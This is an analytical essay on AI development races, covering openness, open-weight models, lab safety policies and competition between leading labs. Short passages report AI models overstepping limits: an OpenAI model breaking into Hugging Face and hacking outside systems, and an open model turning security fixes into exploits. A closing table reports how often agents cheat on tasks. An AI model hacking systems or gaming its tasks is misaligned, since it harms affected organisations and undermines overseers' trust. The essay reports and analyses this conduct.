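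| Chance that most of the AIs are flawed | About 0.015% | 10% |

If a single flawed AI can cause a catastrophe, a shared design is much safer, because only one design could be flawed. If sound AIs can contain a flawed one, independent designs are far better, because almost all of them would have to fail together. OpenAI's founders were relying on containment, but their policy of publishing makes it less likely to work.

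Bostrom raises two further problems. AIs might interact disastrously even if none is faulty on its own, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. And if variety were the best protection, a single developer could build several different AIs and keep them equal in strength more reliably than a race would.

### Openness that doesn't help rivals build AI

Bostrom objects to publishing algorithms and code, but he thinks developers should publish safety methods and let outsiders contribute to safety research, because a laboratory can fool itself about safety more easily than about performance. Developers soon notice if a model can't do a task, but a model with a hidden flaw may look fine for a long time. Outsiders who haven't spent years on the project are more likely to question it.

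Outsiders might also spend more of their effort on safety, since they gain less than the company does from a stronger product. Bostrom notes that openness could have the opposite effect at an exceptionally conscientious laboratory, because outsiders would care less about safety than its own staff. But he warns that nearly every laboratory will believe it is exceptional, which makes this argument a convenient excuse for secrecy.

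He also welcomes openness about a project's goals and how it makes decisions, because this can make a rival's success less frightening. Promises to share would be more believable if projects formed joint ventures or owned stakes in one another. None of these measures requires a laboratory to explain how to build its AI.

Timing also matters. Bostrom thought that AI research published in 2017 might do little harm if the dangerous stage was far off, because the information would have spread by then anyway. A project could start open and close later, much as Sutskever had proposed in his email a year earlier, but then its openness can't serve as a commitment to share.

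Overall, Bostrom judged that openness about science and code would probably increase existential risk, although he called his analysis preliminary. He added that people who care mostly about those alive today might reasonably disagree. For them, a close race has the advantage of making it more likely that everyone gets some share of the benefits, and getting any share matters far more than getting a large one.

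### Would the prize still be worth racing for?

Bostrom's case against pausing in a close race assumes that a developer loses a great deal by falling behind. He writes that it might lose the ability to influence what happens next. Yet he also thinks a close race makes it harder for anyone to monopolise the benefits, and if so, a developer should lose less by coming second. Hanson thinks it loses very little. Bostrom discusses how a smaller prize could make a race less intense, but only where developers have promised to share. He doesn't ask whether closeness alone would have the same effect.

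We can use his six-month example to check how much the prize would have to shrink. Suppose the leader is a few weeks ahead. If it launches now, it will certainly be first, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If it pauses for six months to finish the control work, its own system will be safe, but it will have only a 10% chance of being first. To the leader, a safe second place is worth *G* less than a safe first place and 100 more than a catastrophe. The rival may do the control work too, or it may launch without it and run the same 20% risk.

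| | Rival does the control work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff if it launches now | 0.8*G* − 20 | 0.8*G* − 20 |
| Leader's payoff if it pauses | 0.1*G* | 0.1*G* − 18 |
| The leader pauses if *G* is below | about 29 | about 3 |

A leader that was a year ahead would pause at any value of *G*, because it would still come first. With a lead of weeks and a careful rival, it pauses if first place is worth less than about 29. That condition is demanding, but it could hold if Hanson's argument is right. If the rival is careless, the leader pauses only if first place is worth almost nothing extra, because pausing lowers the world's risk of catastrophe only from 20% to 18%.

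Hanson's defenders could fairly answer that the rival faces the same incentives. If first place is worth little to everyone, the rival also has little reason to skip the control work, and the left-hand column applies. This is true of rivals who understand the danger but not of overconfident ones, and publication makes it more likely that an overconfident rival is near the front.

Continued publication would make pausing less damaging to a developer, because one that stopped for six months could read what its competitors had found and catch up quickly. In a gradual takeoff, it might lose only some customers. This benefit disappears if everybody stops publishing near the end of the race, as OpenAI's founders had privately agreed to do.

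They also believed the prize was enormous. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create one. They also worried that the company structure Musk wanted would let Musk become a dictator himself. Developers act on what they think first place is worth, so even if Hanson is right about its true value, people with these beliefs would not have given up a narrow lead calmly.

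### The 2018 Charter

By early 2018 OpenAI's leaders agreed that they needed far more money but disagreed about how to raise it. In January Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should keep the moral high ground, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted it to be known for refusing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". Musk left the board the next month.

That April the laboratory published a charter promising that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. In the Armstrong model, this would amount to the second team dropping out and giving its resources to the leader, which could then take every precaution.

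The promise is hardest to apply in a close race, the situation it was written for. OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a competitor shared its values, and judge how close that competitor was to AGI even though companies hide their most advanced work. If two laboratories were roughly level and both within two years of AGI, each could believe that it was ahead and that the other should stop. The promise is easy to apply when one laboratory is clearly far ahead, but then the leader already has time to be careful.

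In the Charter, OpenAI also said it was publishing most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of "safety and security concerns". It expected to share more of its work on safety, policy and standards. OpenAI did not give competition as a reason for publishing less, though Karpathy had raised it with Musk in January.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI first held back a model in February 2019. The model, GPT-2, could write several coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would release a technical paper and a much smaller version, but not the full model, its training data or its training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. It linked the decision to its Charter and called it an experiment.

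The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. In May OpenAI released a version with 345 million and gave larger ones to selected partners studying the risks. It released the full model about nine months after the first announcement. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although one group of partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In a survey by other partners, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version.

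Other groups had released larger language models before OpenAI finished its staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI had expected this, and said in February that some researchers could reproduce its results. Holding back a model gives a developer only as much time as its competitors need to build and release a similar one, which is less in a close race. Altman wrote in 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced", but that it had led OpenAI to its strategy of releasing stronger systems step by step so that society could adapt. Since GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, its release provides little evidence about whether a staged release would limit the harm from a dangerous model.

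OpenAI's reasons had changed by March 2023, when it released GPT-4. The technical report was 98 pages long but left out the model's size, the hardware, the training data and the training method. A passage of the report reproduced on downes.ca gives both the competitive landscape and safety as reasons for the omissions. Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition, and that OpenAI didn't want commercial rivals to copy its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, when models were capable enough to do great harm.

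In 2019 OpenAI published a paper explaining how GPT-2 worked but withheld the model from the public. When it began selling access to GPT-4 in 2023, it did not tell competitors how the model worked. Withholding the model makes sense if the danger is misuse, because spammers need a working model and can do little with a research paper. It does little to slow a rival laboratory, which can build its own model from the paper. Withholding the explanation slows rivals while letting the public use the product, so it suits a company trying to protect a lead.

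Sutskever also told The Verge, in an interview quoted on timboucher.ca, that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so openly. He said that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, it made no sense to open-source it. He had already written in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer. At the time he expected the reason to be safety, but when OpenAI did become less open, the main reason was commercial.

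A secret kept for commercial reasons can still make a race safer because, on Bostrom's account, safety depends on whether the leader gets enough time to pause. But the motive gives some indication of how a company will use that time. A company that hides its methods to stay ahead of competitors is likely to use much of its lead for that purpose.

Musk sued over the change. His lawyer argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open-sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. OpenAI (2024) had already said that its mission never implied open-sourcing AGI and that Musk knew this. Its post quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", but ended the quotation from the email just before the remark about recruitment. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, without ruling on whether OpenAI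 had broken its promises, as Goldman explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The emails show that the founders, including Musk, had agreed to become less open as AGI approached, which partly supports OpenAI. But they don't show that GPT-4 was close enough to AGI to justify being less open. Sutskever's remarks to Fortune suggest that he didn't think it was that close.

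### From publishing research to selling access

Altman's 2026 principles still contain the founding aim. He writes that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that he much prefers the second. OpenAI now pursues that aim by getting its products to as many people as possible.

Offering AI as a product spreads its benefits without giving competitors the method, so it leaves the leader more time for safety than publication would. But it protects much less against domination by one company, because customers can use a product only on the company's terms, whereas people who have downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer does. The founders feared that one company would control AGI, and having hundreds of millions of customers wouldn't prevent that.

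The new principles also omit the promise to stop competing with a safer project. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. In a close race, this could be more useful than the old promise, because nobody has to decide which laboratory is ahead. But he doesn't say what would trigger such a period, and he doesn't commit OpenAI to stopping if the others refuse. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the new principles guide its work, but the Charter, which contains the old promise, was still on its website.

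In 2026, the leading American laboratories mostly release their models the way OpenAI released GPT-4. They sell access and publish safety research and test results, but keep the weights of their strongest models and the details of their training secret. This is fairly close to the partial openness that Bostrom recommended, except that outsiders have little say over the laboratories' plans. Rivals also have a good idea of who is ahead, because companies advertise what their models can do. Since 2025, other developers have released downloadable models good enough to weaken the protection that secrecy gives the leaders.

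## Open-weight models close behind the leaders, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model nearly as good as OpenAI's o1. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. OpenAI had been selling access to o1 since the previous autumn but kept its training method secret, which protected the company's lead for about four months. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published a paper explaining how it had trained the model, but did not release the training data.

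R1 and its successors are a real-world test of whether openness keeps leads small and whether small leads make developers less eager to rush.

### DeepSeek R1 and the response to it

Much of the surprise came from how little computing power DeepSeek used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that R1's training took about a tenth as much computation as o1's, although the figure for o1 is a rough guess. An earlier analysis, summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

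Others could copy R1 quickly. The easiest way was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did this itself, training several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on R1's answers. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the largest of these scored 73% and the smallest 29%, compared with 80% for R1. Within days of R1's release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used its training method to teach a small model to solve number puzzles, for about $30 of computing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a public project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. Neither group had a model to rival R1 yet, but both could start from DeepSeek's paper instead of guessing at OpenAI's method.

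Several Chinese laboratories then released their own weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it switched to open ones. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, but two days later it began selling the much stronger GPT-5.

A week after R1 came out, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. A few days later he told Reddit users that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in previous years. Governments mostly worried about privacy and spying. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. These measures didn't affect the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

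R1 was a smaller commercial threat than it looked. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, which is probably an exaggeration. They contrast R1 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open models from the summer of 2026 that can do many of the coding tasks companies pay Anthropic for.

### How many months behind

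Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the leaders. For each day, its researchers take the best open-weight model and find the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. From January to late May 2026, the lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

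This method favors open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the results, and it counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, by then five months old, scored 153.5, so on the scores alone Kimi was at least five months behind. If Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rises from four months to six.

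The measured lag between open models and the leaders may be too short, because developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks and the leading companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. It also found that the gap was smallest around R1's release.

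In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's best model from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

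| Test | When | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI's hacking tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests | Models from April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch's test of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
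| Epoch's hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much for the last rows to show that the gap is growing again. The newsletter Interconnects reported that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came third on one widely used index, behind only Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. Overall, the best open models have stayed between three and ten months behind the leaders, with no steady trend.

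These lags show that keeping methods secret has not given the leaders a long head start, but they don't show that openness keeps leads small, because the leaders are closed. Openness among the followers probably helps them stay close, since each can build on the best model that any of them has released. This openness may not last, because a company with something to protect has less reason to give it away. Meta championed open weights in 2024 but has since sold access to its best models instead, and Alibaba has kept some of its recent models closed.

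### A small lag despite a large gap in computing power

Chinese companies make most of the best open models, and they have far fewer chips than their American competitors. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

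Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity as Horinger. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. One site from each country isn't a representative sample, but after a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

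A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can still be only months behind, because the leader itself had much less not long ago. If both developers' effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows fourfold each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after about 20 months. If copying lets it reach that level with a fifth of the computing power, it only has to double its own, which takes six months. The leader keeps growing at the same rate, so the lag stays at six months.

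In Epoch's essay, Anson Ho examines how much computing power followers can save by copying leaders. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. But the leaders can also read everything that open developers publish. Distillation helps followers more, and Ho tentatively concludes that it can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

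Others doubt that distillation explains much. Interconnects argues that it contributed at most a small part of Kimi K3's ability and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training tasks. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced new defences in October 2026, which it said had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that others could extract by 90% to 99%. These defences may provide a better test of distillation's role. If it accounts for most of the followers' progress, their lag should grow, unless they turn to other companies' models.

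Whether a leader can pause without losing its lead depends partly on how much followers rely on its outputs. A lead of four to seven months is about as long as the control work in Bostrom's example, so stopping for that work would seem to use up the whole lead. But if the leader kept its new model private during the pause, followers would slow down too, unless they could make discoveries without its outputs.

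Computing power also limits how many contenders open weights create. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander writes that he and other critics of OpenAI's original plan didn't yet know how much AI would depend on computing power. He adds that people who download a model today can use it but not improve on it. This second claim is too strong, since other laboratories can learn from the model, but few of them have the chips to build its successor. This fits Bostrom's prediction of a tighter race in which developers differ mainly in computing power and data.

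The lag could still widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will have the computing power of only 141,000 H100s by early 2028. Companies with more chips can also run more AI systems as researchers, so their advantage could grow as AI takes over more of the research.

### Less profit from being first, and less time to earn it

The argument credited to Hanson implies that cheap followers should make a race less intense, because they reduce what the leader earns from being ahead. Data on usage and prices give this some support. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between hundreds of models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a technology executive who says cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and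 can cost up to 50 times less. AISI found a similar difference in one comparison, where Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents on hacking tasks that both models always solved.

An investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, leaving the rest to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at prices based on the assumption that their best models would stay scarce and profitable.

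Being ahead still pays very well, however. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65 billion, much of it from coding. OpenRouter's data also overstate the shift, because most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. And companies may pay most for the 5% of requests that need the best model.

Competitors with cheaper models can also make a leading developer hurry. They match each of its models within months, so it can charge extra only for a newer one. The table uses invented numbers for a company that always charges the same price.

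| Situation | Customers if it keeps its current model | Customers if it releases a better one | Customers gained by releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheap follower | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| A cheap model matches the current one, and many customers need the best | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| A cheap model matches the current one, and few customers need the best | 40 | 45 | 5 |

Without a follower, customers have nowhere better to go, so a month's delay for safety tests costs the company little. In the second row, the follower lowers the company's profits whatever the company does, but each month of delay costs three times as much. In the third row, the company gains little by rushing the new model. So we can't tell from the fall in profits alone whether the company has less reason to race. That depends on how many customers will pay to be a few months ahead of a nearly free alternative.

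The companies' behavior since R1 looks more like the second row. In his first public response to R1, Altman promised to release models sooner. This is the clearest link between an open follower and a leader's schedule, but it is weak evidence that the schedule changed. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, eleven days after R1, but it had announced in December that the model would come out around then.

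Later release dates don't clearly show whether open-weight models sped up the leaders. According to Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and five numbered successors by late April 2026, at intervals of four to fourteen weeks. Over a similar period, Anthropic released new versions of Opus every ten to sixteen weeks, with no clear trend. GPT-5.5 scored only about 8 points higher than GPT-5, so OpenAI may have been releasing smaller improvements more often instead of progressing faster. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that closed rivals mattered at least as much as open ones.

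The followers hurry as well. The investor Tomasz Tunguz noted that Alibaba previewed its next large model three days after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

There is also little sign that lower prices have discouraged the leaders from investing. More than a year after R1, American companies were building data centres on a scale that Epoch's essay describes as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. They may still expect a large reward for being first, or they may think that owning more chips is the best way to stay ahead of followers who can copy everything else.

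A leader can also respond by keeping its best model private or offering it only to selected customers. This gives followers fewer outputs to copy and protects the lead without requiring the leader to develop faster. But the leader gives up revenue that might have paid for a delay.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

Open weights became a political issue in the summer of 2026 because an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Axios pointed out that K3 appeared only ten weeks after Amodei estimated, in May, that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. But K3's high scores were on general benchmarks, so they didn't show that Amodei was wrong about hacking.

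On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter against restricting open weights (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). It had 25 signatories at first, without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, which said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities.

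The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, lower prices and prevent a few companies from controlling AI. They concede that a developer can't recall released weights, but say defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that closed models can also fail or leak, with fewer outsiders able to spot the problem. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and ask lawmakers to deal separately with unlawful copying. They don't discuss whether more competition could make developers less careful.

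Many advocates of open models have a financial interest in them. Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that wider use of open models would sell more of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia earns money whichever developer wins, so it loses nothing when model makers' profits fall. It has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October. The closed laboratories also have a financial interest, because open models threaten their valuations. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, asks who will pay for training if open developers have been relying on work that the closed ones funded. If nobody can recover the cost of going first, the leaders might slow down because they run out of money.

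Alexander expects open weights to prove unsustainable, because anyone can retrain a downloaded model to ignore its safeguards, but he would not put political effort into a ban now. His main reason is that open models lag the leading ones by what he estimates is about six months. If the leading companies learn to control their AI and open models become dangerous, he thinks the controlled systems will have six months to warn people and prepare defences. If criminals use open models for hacking, he expects the damage to be bad enough to provoke a ban but survivable. He takes biological attacks more seriously, but expects governments to react to weak attacks, which he thinks will come before devastating ones.

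This is reasonable for hacking, where attacks are common and most of the damage is recoverable, but riskier for biological weapons. Alexander admits that such attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. The faster the leaders race, the more likely that becomes, because AI improves more between one attempt and the next. His six months also help only if the leader notices the danger and spends the time on defence instead of its next model.

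AISI's results support both his hope and his worry. The lag gives defenders who can use the best closed models some time to prepare before others can download models with similar abilities. But the safeguards on the open models hardly hindered AISI's tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. DeepSeek also can't monitor everyone who runs a downloaded copy, whereas the developer of a closed model can monitor its users. So, as with GPT-2, a leader's caution about release gains only months, unless the followers are cautious too.

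People disagree about whether defenders can use that time. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the break-in by OpenAI's model. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, as saying that criminals can change tactics in a week and hospitals can't. In October, Epoch reported that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Publishing a fix can therefore help an attacker who has an open model, much as publishing research helps a rival developer.

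American lawmakers had not passed a general ban by October 2026. Their proposals mainly concern who made a model and who may buy it:

- The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models, or software built on them.
- A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models from ten Chinese companies, as well as models substantially derived from them, including by distillation.
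- Another bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.
- A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.

Senator Tom Cotton also asked the government for broader limits on contractors' use of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*.

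The purchasing rules would barely extend the leaders' head start, because Chinese developers could keep copying American methods and releasing weights. But the rules would protect American companies from some low-priced competition, which makes first place more valuable and could strengthen the incentive to race. Promoting American open models would reduce those companies' profits but put more developers close to the leaders.

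A power to block unsafe models could delay a dangerous release by a company under American law, whether its weights were open or closed, but it could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a similar model a few months later. An American company that had to wait would have to weigh the extra time for testing against the chance that its rival would catch up. China's agreement to similar limits would change that choice more than any rule about which models American officials may buy.

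## Several nearly equal laboratories in 2026 and their calls to slow down

An American company that holds back a model for testing is more likely to be overtaken by an American competitor than by a Chinese one. In 2026, the best open-weight models were several months behind the leading models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were often only weeks apart. Their race is the closest real case to the conditions in Hanson's argument. If small leads make developers less eager to hurry, these two companies should have been moving slowly.

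### How close the leaders are

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's general index for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of mid-2026, Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead was a little over three months, held by OpenAI's o1. Between August 2025 and November 2026, first place passed from one company to another at least five times. OpenAI lost it to Google and took it back 23 days later, lost it to Anthropic in June 2026, took it back with GPT-6 Astra, and lost it to Anthropic again in November.

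The June change rested on a one-point difference. ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had scored Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. Another version of Epoch AI's table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. The plausible range for each model runs from about 158 to about 170, so no outsider could tell which was ahead.

The next table shows where five companies stood in Epoch AI's scores on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. The last column gives the time since another company first reached a higher score.

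| Company | Best model | Score | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 7 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 4 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 148.9 | 10 months |

Only two of the five laboratories were nearly equal. Google and Meta trailed those two by about as much as the best open-weight models did, and xAI scored lower than GLM-5.2, which anyone could download a week later.

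The gaps also change with release dates. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take four months. Yet on 17 November Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI must have had its model nearly ready when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so the lead that outsiders saw was mostly a difference in timing.

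Meta and xAI were still behind in the autumn. On a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder 44. Elon Musk said in November that xAI's next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of 50 professional tax assignments, Muse Wonder passed 6% of attempts, Grok 4.7 5% and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%. Those differences are too small to rank the three, but the results suggest that a company can be months behind overall and still compete for a particular group of customers.

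### Whether being level made them less hurried

The leading companies have been nearly equal since 2024, and there is little sign that this has eased the race between them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models within about ten days in November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) described Google as still accelerating its releases, although Google's latest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was only slightly more capable than the one before and about 17% cheaper per task. Frequent small releases aren't dangerous in themselves and may be safer than rare large ones, but they suggest that these companies think releasing a few weeks earlier matters.

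Reports about testing are more worrying. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, under pressure to keep its competitive edge, sometimes gave staff and outside testers only days to check a new model for dangers, when they had once had months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises that report but doesn't say whether the executives were thinking about competitors. The New York Times report is evidence of carelessness, but only the Financial Times report connects carelessness to the race.

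Some laboratories have also shown restraint. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. In September, Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu notes that the company was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

An involuntary pause in June is more informative. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts how the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Three months later, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) still described Anthropic as winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row. Losing twenty days evidently didn't ruin the company, which is what Hanson would expect. But OpenAI was under restrictions for part of that time, so the episode is weaker evidence of what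 happens to a company that stops alone.

The companies' valuations are consistent with Hanson's argument, which needs second place to be valuable, but they are also consistent with a winner-take-all race. According to Basu, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of more than $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public, and OpenAI was raising money at about $1.4 trillion. Investors may expect the second company to be worth about 70% as much as the first. Or they may expect the winner to get $3.4 trillion and the loser nothing, and give Anthropic a 59% chance of winning, which would produce about the same valuations.

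Amodei thinks close competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how Anthropic uses recruitment to spread responsible practices. When a candidate joins because of one, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. The tactic depends on rivals being close enough to compete for the same people. He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

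In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that it pulls its competitors into both. He doesn't consider this worthwhile if even the best available practices are still inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Recruitment probably does spread practices that candidates can see and that take little time. It seems less likely that a company would lose so many recruits by shortening a test that it would choose to give up its lead instead.

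### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

The big developers' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards a dangerous model needs. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must confirm that the release happened, announce the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer, a condition meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

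Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause from 2024. Anthropic reasoned that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to a serious danger that a competitor had already created. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

This is the logic of Polborn's model, in which a developer that is stricter than the laxest one puts itself at a disadvantage without protecting anyone. OpenAI's last condition limits how far standards can fall. Two companies with that rule couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But both could lower their standards to just above those of a careless third company.

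In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. Under its new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that there was a significant risk of catastrophe. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

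That is nearly the Armstrong model as company policy, since the developer spends time on safety only if it has a lead. But in a tie, the rule may apply to nobody. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have honestly said that they weren't sure they were ahead. Amodei nevertheless wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible, but a company can believe that safe AI is possible and still take a large risk with its next model.

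This counts against the view credited to Hanson. On that view, companies this close together should have had little to gain from relaxing their safeguards, yet all three reserved the right to relax them because of what a competitor might do.

### How often the models cheat

If being in a close race or falling behind makes developers careless, that might show up in how their models behave. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published a tracker of how often AI agents cheat on the tasks they are given, based on its own tests in 25 scenarios.

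| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

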